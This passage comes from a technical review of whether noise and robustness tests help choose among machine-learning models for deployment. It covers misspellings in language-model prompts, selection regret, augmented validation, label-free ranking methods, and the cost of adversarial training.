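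They focus on whether voting among several answers protects a model from noise, but their tables also show how the models rank. When each model gives a single answer, the six models rank in the same order by average accuracy over the four benchmarks on clean questions, under every kind of synthetic noise and under Wikipedia misspellings. The accuracy drops are much less consistent. Under heavy punctuation noise, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B lose the least accuracy and Mistral 7B loses the most (5.5 points). Under Wikipedia misspellings, Mistral loses the least (5.6 points), because the other models' losses grow while its own barely changes. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of drops is only 0.12.

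On individual benchmarks, where some models are closely matched, the noise test sometimes predicts the ranking under Wikipedia misspellings better than the clean ranking does. The next table gives Kendall's τ between that ranking and several others, for single answers.

| Ranking by | MMLU mathematics | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Punctuation, 10 per cent | 0.87 | 0.60 |
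| Punctuation, 30 per cent | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Punctuation, 50 per cent | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Aimed keyboard typos | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On the MMLU questions, Qwen3 4B narrowly beats Qwen3 14B with clean text but loses to it with real misspellings. The two stronger levels of punctuation noise also put Qwen3 14B ahead. On MATH, three models score within 1.2 points of each other with clean text, and the misspellings exactly reverse their order. Heavier punctuation noise reproduces more of this reversed order.

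This is encouraging for noise tests, but it depends on four pairs of models and took 25 runs to detect. On MATH, single-run accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so comparing one run of each model would put Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B in the wrong order on clean questions about 40 per cent of the time. Alavi and colleagues drew their answers with different random seeds, so their runs vary more than the nearly deterministic runs in *Brittlebench*.

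The misspellings aren't all typing errors either. A rule that collects one-letter edits also collects grammar corrections and changes from one real word to another. In one of Alavi and colleagues' examples, a woman bakes muffins "with four" of her ducks' eggs. When "with" is changed to "Width", the model doesn't subtract those four eggs. A ranking under such errors partly reflects how well models guess missing information.

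### Imitating the typist

A simulator based on the keyboard layout mostly avoids real-word substitutions of this kind. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MulTypo, built for 12 languages. It replaces a letter only with a neighbour on the same row of the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It puts more errors in longer words and leaves first letters and numbers unchanged.

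Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo made the typos in 15 of the sentences, and a naive program that ignored keyboard layout made those in the other 15. In English, the average participant judged the typos natural in 10 of the MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the others. The naive program scored higher only in Arabic, and that difference could be due to chance.

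They then compared both programs with Wikipedia misspellings, using one model, Gemma 3 4B. The figures are the model's accuracy on school mathematics, averaged over three or four languages.

| Words with an error, per cent | Naive typos | Wikipedia misspellings | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At the lowest rate, MulTypo does nearly the same damage as the Wikipedia misspellings, while the naive typos do too much. At higher rates, MulTypo does too little damage. Zhao and colleagues describe its effect as generally lying between those of the other two, but across all five tasks it does the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons.

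This part of the study tests only one model, so it measures average loss and can't show whether a ranking changes. The main experiment covers 18 models but uses only MulTypo's errors. These errors can change a ranking. In Russian, the Gemma models score higher than the Qwen models on clean text (57.3 to 55.0) but lower when a tenth of the words contain typos (50.5 to 52.4). Nobody has checked whether real Russian misspellings would also reverse their order.

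### Typing and dictation

A noise test based on typos may also be wrong for people who speak their prompts. Hu and colleagues compared six kinds of keyboard error with 11 changes that come from speech or from dictation software, such as "um", false starts and sentences rewritten by a program. They ran five models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, plus the 164 problems in HumanEval, with five random seeds.

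Typos that hit a neighbouring key lowered scores by 3.1 points and those that hit a random key by 3.6, so the realistic typos were only slightly less harmful here. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of typos, accuracy stayed flat until about 12 per cent of words contained an error, then fell. *Brittlebench*'s default is far above that level, so it may rank models by how they handle text that few users would send.

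The six spoken versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7 per cent in relative terms, compared with 3.0 per cent for the keyboard errors. The largest drop, 24.1 per cent, came from a rewrite that compressed the question, though that rewrite sometimes also changed the question's meaning. Across 18 perturbations, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the share of original tokens that remained.

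The gap between speech and typing appeared only when models had to write out a solution, not on multiple-choice questions. It also depended on whether the model could reason before answering. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on 164 arithmetic problems with its reasoning switched on and off. Random wrong letters lowered its score by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. Conversational phrasing lowered its score by 6.4 points without reasoning and 5.5 with it. A ranking of models by their resistance to typos with reasoning off could therefore change once users switch reasoning on.

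Hu and colleagues report losses for each model but don't compare rankings. All of their errors are simulated, including the speech errors, which a language model produced by rewriting the written questions. They describe the damage from their keyboard errors as what a deployed system "actually receives", which is too strong without a count of the errors users make.

### Does robustness follow from mastery?

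In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because a model that has mastered a task can do it however the question is worded. If they are right, models would rank the same on noisy prompts as on clean ones, and the noise test would be unnecessary.

They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six classification data sets. Each question appeared in 24 configurations that varied the paraphrase, the number of worked examples, the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks words) and the kind of noise, such as a random string at each end. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 pairs of model and data set, average performance explained 92.4 per cent of the variance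 in this consistency.

However, most of that variance is between tasks. Average accuracy runs from 45 per cent on GPQA to 97 per cent on IMDB film reviews, so a line through all the points mainly shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks. A buyer needs to compare several models on one task. On IMDB, all nine models score between 95 and 97 per cent, yet their consistency ranges from 81 to 94 per cent. The performance score also averages over the same 24 configurations, including the noisy ones, so it doesn't measure clean accuracy alone.

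Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' own results include a counterexample. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b score within about a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model is consistent on 78 per cent of them and the smaller on 56 per cent. With 100 questions, that gap is more than three standard errors, so a test with perturbed prompts would separate two models that look equal on clean accuracy.

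Their argument fits the results for the nine models that kept their order under Wikipedia misspellings and for the word changes in *Brittlebench*. When models differ widely in ability, errors in the prompt leave the clean ranking mostly unchanged. The argument is weakest for closely matched models, such as the three on MATH, which are the ones a buyer most needs help choosing between.

### Prompts that people actually sent

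None of the studies described here pairs synthetic perturbations with logged user prompts across many models. Alavi and colleagues come closest, testing six models on real misspellings, but they took the misspellings from Wikipedia editors and inserted them into textbook questions. Users make other mistakes, such as leaving out context, switching languages partway through a prompt and sending words that autocorrect has changed.

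A company with permission to use its logs could run the missing comparison. An editor would correct a sample of prompts that contain errors, without changing their meaning, and a program would add synthetic errors to the corrected versions. Every candidate model would answer all three versions several times, and graders would score the answers without knowing which model or version each came from. The synthetic test would be worth using if its ranking matched the ranking on the original prompts better than the ranking on the corrected prompts did.

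## Does choosing by the noise test give a better deployed model?

A buyer deploys one model, and the order of the others then makes no difference. Two rankings can agree closely overall and still disagree about which model comes first. A more direct way to judge a test is by its selection regret, the accuracy lost by deploying the model it ranks first instead of the best one available. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, define regret as a difference in loss on the data the buyer cares about. In terms of accuracy,

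regret = real-use accuracy of the best candidate − real-use accuracy of the chosen candidate.

A noise test helps the buyer if its regret is lower than the regret of choosing by clean accuracy.

### Regret and correlation

Six invented models show how far regret and correlation can diverge.

| Model | Accuracy in real use | Place in test 1 | Place in test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 1 | 6 |
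| C | 74 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 66 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 62 | 6 | 2 |

Test 1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with real use, but it puts B first, so its regret is 7 points. Test 2 has a correlation of −0.14 but a regret of zero. A buyer who used test 2 was lucky and has little reason to expect it to work again with other models.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) found a milder mismatch in real data. Zaveri trained an image classifier with each of 64 hyperparameter settings (choices made before training, such as the learning rate). In each of eight tasks, the classifier had to work on a domain, or kind of image, that was absent from its training data. Zaveri compared three ways of choosing a setting without seeing the new domain.

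| Score used to choose | Average Spearman correlation with accuracy on the new domain | Average regret, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Average accuracy on training domains left out one at a time | 0.82 | 2.06 |
| The same average minus its standard deviation across domains | 0.75 | 1.16 |

The score with the lowest correlation had just over half the regret of the score with the next-lowest correlation. Most of the 64 settings were never close to the best, and a score can rank those well but still put the best few in the wrong order.

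Regret is measured in accuracy, not accuracy drop. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements on clean data could identify the CIFAR-10 network with the smallest gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on altered images. They warn that choosing the smallest gap can favour a network that is less accurate on both the training and the altered images.

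### Augmented validation

The most direct evidence that a noise test can improve the choice comes from *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024). It studies how a developer with labelled images from only one source can choose a training method for a model that will be used on other kinds of image. Developers usually choose by clean accuracy on a validation set, a portion of the source images kept out of training.

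Efthymiadis and colleagues altered the validation images instead. They used all 76 augmentations in a public software library, which sorts them into ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather. They made ten versions of each image, each with one randomly chosen augmentation from a different group, and used the same altered images in all experiments.

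Most of the candidates were variants of Efthymiadis and colleagues' own method, which trains a network on outlines of objects as well as ordinary images. The variants differed in whether they used outlines in training, testing or both, and in whether the training images were augmented. The researchers trained more than 4,500 networks and used each validation set to choose both a variant and its learning rate. The table gives the chosen network's accuracy on the new images, and the last column gives the best accuracy that any choice could have achieved.

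| Training images and new images | Network | Chosen by clean validation | Chosen by augmented validation | Chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs; paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | ViT-Small | 68.7 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| The same | ResNet-18 | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| Photographs; clip art, paintings and sketches (Mini-DomainNet) | ResNet-18 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| The same | AlexNet | 39.8 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
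| Handwritten digits; house numbers and other digits | LeNet | 72.5 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Photographs in one setting; in five others (NICO++) | ResNet-18 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Tissue from three hospitals; from two others (Camelyon17) | ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

Choosing models by augmented validation gave better results than choosing by clean validation in every row. The chosen models reached more than 98 per cent of the best possible accuracy on average, a relative improvement of 15.4 per cent over clean validation. Average regret fell from 9.3 points to 0.6.

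The augmented set is ten times as large as the clean one, but size doesn't explain its advantage. When the augmented set had only one altered version of each image, so that the two sets were equal in size, augmented validation still predicted accuracy on PACS much better than clean validation did.

Choosing by augmented instead of clean validation also helped when the candidates were four published methods by other researchers, ordinary training and one variant of the new method. It raised accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and 7.3 on Mini-DomainNet. Clean accuracy had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on the new images, so a developer relying on it would have rejected most of the methods that worked.

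### Methods and learning rates

When Efthymiadis and colleagues fixed the method and tuned only the learning rate, the relative gain from augmented validation shrank to 1.6 per cent, or 1.0 point. A bad learning rate leaves a network poorly trained and less accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so clean validation can detect it. Training on outlines mainly changes how the network handles unfamiliar images. On PACS, seven variants using the larger network tied on clean validation.

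Augmented validation left an average regret of about 0.6 points in both experiments. Clean validation left 9.3 points when choosing a method but only 1.6 when tuning the learning rate, so there was much less to gain from switching to augmented validation there. The gain when tuning the weight given to the outlines in training was in between, at 2.3 points.

Clean validation already did well in Zaveri's second experiment, which tested whether a further selection step could improve on it. Zaveri drew a rule from the first eight tasks: keep the 16 settings with the best clean validation accuracy, then pick the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy on left-out training domains. Zaveri fixed this rule before trying it on 14 new tasks, with images from wildlife cameras and car interiors. Compared with clean validation alone, the rule gained 0.1 points on average (95 per cent interval −0.7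 to 1.0) and did worse in nine of the 14 tasks.

This rule uses real differences between domains rather than augmentation. In the first eight tasks, clean validation had left less than a point of regret, which was smaller than the random variation in training. In 11 of the 14 new tasks, the model chosen by the rule beat the one chosen by clean validation with some random seeds and lost with others.

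Zaveri also noticed, after seeing the results, that the rule did better when the setting it picked ranked higher on clean validation. It won five of the eight tasks where its pick ranked second to eighth, and none of the six where its pick ranked ninth to sixteenth. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a robustness test is best used to choose among models already near the top on clean accuracy.

### Keeping training and validation apart

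Some of the variants trained on augmentations that also appeared in the validation set, which would have inflated their scores. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore trained these variants on half of the augmentation groups and validated them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two scores. After choosing a variant, they trained the final network with all ten groups.

When they skipped this step, the validation set overestimated the variants trained on its augmentations. It also overestimated ACVC, one of the published methods, and they suspect this is because ACVC's training uses some of the same augmentations.

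A buyer of finished models can't separate the groups this way, because doing so requires retraining. The low regrets in the table are therefore better evidence for developers choosing a training method than for buyers choosing among other companies' models.

### Photographs, hospitals and drawings

The gains on drawings may come partly from a match between the augmentations and the methods. Like ImageNet-R's renditions, the drawings disturb texture, and so do many of the augmentations. One group of augmentations also works directly on edges. A validation set made with these augmentations could favour networks trained on outlines, which are the right choice for sketches and cartoons.

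NICO++ is a harder check, because both the training images and the new images are real photographs. The domains are autumn, dim light, grass, outdoor, rock and water. Augmented validation picked the best method, but the gain was only 2.3 points. Training on NICO++ took so long that there were only three variants to choose from, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. When Efthymiadis and colleagues tuned only the learning rate on these photographs, augmented validation did 0.1 to 0.2 points worse than clean validation.

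The largest gain, 14.8 points, was on the hospital data, where the shift is real and looks nothing like a drawing. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. Clean validation picked ordinary training, which scored 78.7 per cent here, but Efthymiadis and colleagues also list a published result of 86.4 per cent for the same method on the same hospitals. Against that figure, the gain would be about 7 points, which would still matter a great deal in detecting tumours.

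None of these experiments included a test with Gaussian noise alone. The low regret was measured using a broad set of augmentations, and choosing models by a narrow noise test might have led to much worse choices.

### Ranking with unlabelled data

A buyer who can collect inputs from the new environment may not need to simulate it. Labeling those inputs is often the expensive part, but several methods rank models without labels.

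*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scores based on a model's outputs on the new, unlabelled inputs. Some also use labelled source data. Confidence is the probability a model gives its top answer. Dispersity is how evenly its answers spread over the classes. A model that performs badly after a shift may have low confidence, or it may put almost everything in one class with high confidence, so a good score has to detect both failures.

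Their best score on average, the nuclear norm, does this in one calculation. Write the model's probabilities as a table P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm ‖P‖* is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies along independent directions. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k)·n).

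With four inputs and two classes, a model that is certain every time scores 1 if it predicts each class twice and 0.71 if it always predicts the same class. A model that always splits its probability equally between the classes scores 0.5.

The next table gives Spearman's correlation between several scores and the models' true accuracy on the new data (for the wildlife cameras, F1, a related measure). The thresholded score uses labelled source data to find a confidence level t such that the share of inputs with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates the model's accuracy on the new data as the share of new inputs with confidence above t.

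| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six shifted ImageNet test sets | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with strong Gaussian noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Objects in other visual styles (DomainNet) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The thresholded score works well on the ImageNet sets but almost fails on the tissue slides, apparently because a threshold set on the source data doesn't suit them. The nuclear norm is more dependable, but Deng and colleagues don't compare it with ranking by clean accuracy, which is already nearly perfect on sets such as ImageNetV2. They also report correlations rather than regret, so their results don't show how much accuracy a buyer would lose by taking the top-ranked model instead of the best one.

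The nuclear norm needs the probabilities for every class, which many commercial suppliers don't provide, and it applies only to classification. It also assumes the right answers are spread fairly evenly across the classes. If 98 per cent of a clinic's slides are healthy, an accurate model will put nearly everything in one class and get a low score. In tests that followed one model across many data sets, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one.

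Importance-weighted validation avoids some of these limits and also works for regression. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that stand in for physical simulations, uses it to choose settings without target labels. It gives each labelled source example x a weight

β(x) = p_new(x) / p_source(x),

which is how much more common such inputs are in the new environment, and then averages the model's weighted errors. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of bright pictures and 60 per cent of dark ones. If dark pictures make up a tenth of the source data but half of the new data, its estimated accuracy falls from 91.5 to 77.5 per cent. The method fails if the new inputs have no counterpart in the source data, or if the relation between inputs and right answers has changed.

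The nuclear norm also fails when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In the earlier reversal example, the classifier that relied on backgrounds would give confident, evenly spread answers in the field and get every one wrong.

### Ranking places instead of models

In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) estimated how accurate a given text classifier would be in different domains. This helps with deciding where to deploy a classifier, but not with choosing between classifiers. They trained a second model on labelled examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers in one domain. It then predicted which of the classifier's answers would be wrong in other domains, and the share of predicted errors gave an estimated accuracy for each domain.

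Gemma 3 12B was the best error predictor on offensive tweets from 15 American cities, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 between the estimated and true order of the cities. On Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, its correlation was −0.02, and the best predictor, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.39.

Rammouz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the spread of the true accuracies, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities and 1.5 across product categories. The correlations rose when they artificially widened the gaps between accuracies. A buyer comparing closely matched models should expect the same difficulty, although the study didn't test this. The change of best predictor is also a problem, because a user without labels can't tell which predictor to trust.

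### Labelling a few inputs

Labeling a small number of inputs can resolve much of this uncertainty. Kay and colleagues report that methods without labels have often been unreliable, and propose a method called CODA that chooses which inputs a person should label. It starts by provisionally treating the models' majority prediction as correct. It then selects the input whose label is expected to reveal the most about which model is best, updates its estimates once a person has labeled it, and repeats.

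Choosing which inputs to label saves effort because many labels don't help compare the models. If two models disagree on 10 per cent of inputs, only about ten of 100 random labels can separate them. On 26 image or text tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80 per cent of the time.

Choosing by the noise test can select a poor model when one class dominates. On CoLA, which tests whether models can tell if sentences are grammatical, this method selected a model that gave the same answer for every sentence. Adding some randomly chosen labels would help a buyer notice such a model.

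None of these studies compares its method with a noise test. Data from the new environment should still take priority, because they contain the real shift. A buyer with representative inputs and full class probabilities can rank the candidates by nuclear norm, then use a few dozen labels to compare the top-ranked ones. The noise test remains useful before any such inputs exist, or when a supplier returns only answers without probabilities and nobody can label the inputs.

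### If the buyer will fine-tune the model

Many buyers train their chosen language model further on their own task. This changes the parameters of the model they deploy, so the ranking of the models as supplied may be the wrong one to use.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 open-weight models on each of 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training examples. They fine-tuned each model for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, and used a separate validation set to choose which version to keep.

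The models as supplied ranked quite differently across benchmarks, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 between benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put 88 per cent of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

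Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models' unequal preparation for benchmarks. One model may have seen many multiple-choice science questions in training and another very few, so a science benchmark partly measures practice. Fine-tuning gives every model similar practice, so the remaining differences reflect how well each can learn the task.

Strong support for this explanation comes from models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). Zhang and colleagues ranked these models by how well they predicted ordinary new text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to reveal differences that were already there. However, the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and agreement would probably be lower among a buyer's few finalists of similar size.

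Zhang and colleagues didn't test noisy inputs, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning also brings noise rankings closer to rankings in real use. Fine-tuning can change a noise score, as further training on the benchmark's own distortions did in *LAION-C*. A buyer who plans to fine-tune should therefore fine-tune each finalist first, keep the test perturbations out of that training, and run the noise test on the resulting models. A buyer who won't or can't fine-tune should test the models as supplied.

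## How do cost and validity compare with robust training?

A buyer who can train a model from scratch can also prepare for a shift through robust training. The two main methods are adversarial training and distributionally robust training. Neither replaces a noise test, which measures finished models without changing them, because robust training produces a new model that someone still has to test. A developer can train a few robust candidates and run the noise test on them alongside ordinary models.

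### The training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training examples:

min over θ of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The loss ℓ grows as the model's output for input x gets further from the right answer y. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each input:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the alteration and ε limits its size, for example by capping how much any pixel may change. Developers can't find the worst δ exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as repeatedly modifying an input to raise the loss while keeping it within a distance ε of the original. For each batch of training images, the steps are:

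1. Start from the original images, or from random points within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change exceeds ε, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
5. Update the model's parameters once, using the altered images.

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, use the common settings of K = 7, a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit lets each pixel change by at most about 3 per cent of its range.

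Distributionally robust training minimises the worst average loss over a set 𝒬 of possible data distributions:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Adversarial training is a special case, in which 𝒬 contains every distribution that results from moving each input by at most ε. In another common version, the developer divides the data into groups, such as hospitals or regions, and minimises the loss of the worst group. A standard algorithm does this by adjusting a weight for each group:

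1. Give all groups equal weight.
2. Draw a batch and calculate the average loss of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

With η = 0.1 and two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.2, one round moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.475 and 0.525. The group with the higher loss gains weight until the model improves on it.

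Developers without group labels can weight single examples. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, include a method of this kind, which minimises

t · log E[exp(ℓ/t)].

Each example then has a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/t), where ℓ is its loss. At t = 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. This helps if high losses come from a neglected group, but it also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, which have high losses too.

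### The cost for one ImageNet classifier

A forward pass runs one image through the network to get an answer. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on the parameters and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and a typical training run lasts 90 epochs (passes through the training data).

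| Task | Calculation | Forward-pass equivalents, millions | Per cent of an ordinary training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, highest severity only | 15 × 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 15 × 5 × 50,000 | 3.75 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary training | 90 × 1.28 million × 3 | 346 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, one attack step | Ordinary × 2 | 691 | 200 |
| Adversarial training, three attack steps | Ordinary × 4 | 1,382 | 400 |
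| Adversarial training, seven attack steps | Ordinary × 8 | 2,765 | 800 |

The full noise test takes about 1 per cent of the compute of an ordinary training run. Some researchers reduce this further by testing only at the highest severity, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) does in its detailed results, but then they can't see whether the ranking changes at lower severities.

The calculation assumes that images are the same size in training and testing and that each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass. It leaves out failed runs, tuning, and the work of making or loading corrupted images. It also assumes that the candidate models already exist. A buyer who has to train them first needs those training runs whether or not a noise test follows.

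Measured times suggest that adversarial training takes less than eight times as long as ordinary training, at least on small images. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), an epoch of ordinary training for a ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20 attack steps took 123.85 seconds, or 6.4 times as long. Counting passes would give an estimate of 21 times. If every attack step takes the same time, each adds 5.2 seconds, and seven-step training would take 2.9 times as long as ordinary training. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply a ratio of about 4.3 for networks that classify handwritten digits.

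The figures are lower partly because an attack step needs the slopes of the loss only with respect to the pixels, so the program can skip the slopes for the parameters. An ordinary epoch also includes work, such as loading data, that the attack steps don't repeat. Neither measurement can have used ImageNet, because no single graphics card can process 1.28 million images in 19 seconds. The factor could be closer to eight for a large network that keeps the hardware fully busy.

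Developers can further reduce the computation needed for adversarial training in several ways. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three attack steps instead of ten for ImageNet, where it reports that computation still limits adversarial training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trains selectively, which cuts a run on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 230 to 114 minutes. It also reports higher accuracy under attack than full PGD training. Even with these savings, training still takes more computation than testing.

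*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports that one pass over the ImageNet test set took 3 minutes and 8 seconds on two A100 graphics cards. At that rate, the noise test on ImageNet-C, which needs 75 passes, would take just under four hours. The timing includes a defence that cleans the images before classifying them, so an ordinary classifier should be faster.

Distributionally robust training by reweighting adds only a little arithmetic to each update. Much of the work is in preparation and tuning. The group version needs a group label for each of the 1.28 million images. The version without labels needs a value for t, and Blanchet and colleagues tried ten. Ten full runs on ImageNet would take about 3.5 billion forward-pass equivalents, enough computation for more than 900 noise tests. Some other versions are impractical at this scale. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*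 (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes one that solves a problem with n² variables at every update, where n is the number of examples. For ImageNet, that would be 1.6 trillion variables.

### What a good result establishes

A noise test averages performance over the chosen noise, so a model can score well and still fail under a small change of a kind that random noise almost never produces. Adversarial training teaches the model to resist such changes, but only up to a limit ε, such as 8/255 per pixel. A new camera angle changes many pixels by far more than that, so resistance within the limit doesn't guarantee that the model will handle the new angle.

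Adversarial training also does not prove that a model resists every change within the limit, because PGD may miss the worst one. Randomised smoothing gives a proof. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes the class that the model chooses most often. If the model would choose that class for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above a half, and the noise has standard deviation s, no change shorter than s·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 1.16. This is similar to the earlier link between errors under noise and the nearest error, but the guarantee covers the vote, not the model's answer on a single clean image. Randomised smoothing can also take a lot of computation. The ImageNet training pipeline in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) took about 115.8 hours, with one step spread over 128 graphics cards.

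Distributionally robust training optimises for the worst case over 𝒬, so its value depends on whether 𝒬 includes the shift that occurs. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that real data sets contain natural shifts that may go unnoticed, and a developer can't define groups for a shift nobody has noticed. A low worst-group loss in training may also not carry over to new data, because a large network can memorise the training examples in every group.

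The gains from robust training have been unreliable in practice. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on patient data, and none consistently improved overall or worst-group performance over ordinary training. Simpler changes, such as sampling the groups equally or choosing the model that performed best on its worst group, typically did better than distributionally robust training. Some of the patient groups were small, so the comparison could have missed modest gains.

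### Adversarially trained models on natural images

Adversarial training might still help under natural shift if it leads a network to rely on more stable features. Taori and colleagues tested this on the neighbouring video frames described earlier, scoring each model by its worst answer and measuring effective robustness relative to its accuracy on one chosen frame from each clip.

| Test set | Effective robustness, all adversarially trained models | Effective robustness, ResNet-50s only | Accuracy of those ResNet-50s minus that of the ordinary ResNet-50 |
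|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 6.7 | 4.3 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 4.9 | 3.9 | −0.7 |

Adversarial training clearly makes a model's answers steadier from frame to frame. But on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it makes the ResNet-50s much less accurate on single frames. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend line, this loss of accuracy takes away 12.8 points and the added steadiness restores only 4.3. The ordinary model is the better choice for someone who wants correct answers, but someone who mainly wants a video label that doesn't flicker might prefer an adversarially trained one.

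Robust training does better on drawings and other renditions. On ImageNet-R, one model trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The most accurate model trained without extra data reached 57.8 per cent, and it also used adversarial examples in training. But Taori and colleagues found that PGD-trained models became less robust to changes in contrast, so the benefit depends on the type of shift. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture.

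*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the lost accuracy. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies 76.15 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, with adversarially trained versions. The table covers three versions that differ in the limit on the total length of the alteration. Apart from the limit, all figures are percentages of the unaltered validation images.

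| Limit ε in training | Accuracy of the robust model | Only the robust model is right | Only the ordinary model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 4.63 | 7.61 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 4.28 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 3.61 | 16.93 |

These are ordinary test images, so the results don't measure performance under a natural shift, but they do indicate how much the mix of images would have to change before the robust model was the better choice. With ε = 1, images that only the robust model gets right would have to become 2.3 times as common relative to those that only the ordinary model gets right. With ε = 3, the factor is 4.7. It would be hard to predict which images only the robust model will get right. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2 per cent from the edges, about a third of the images in this group left it, and a similar number of others joined it.

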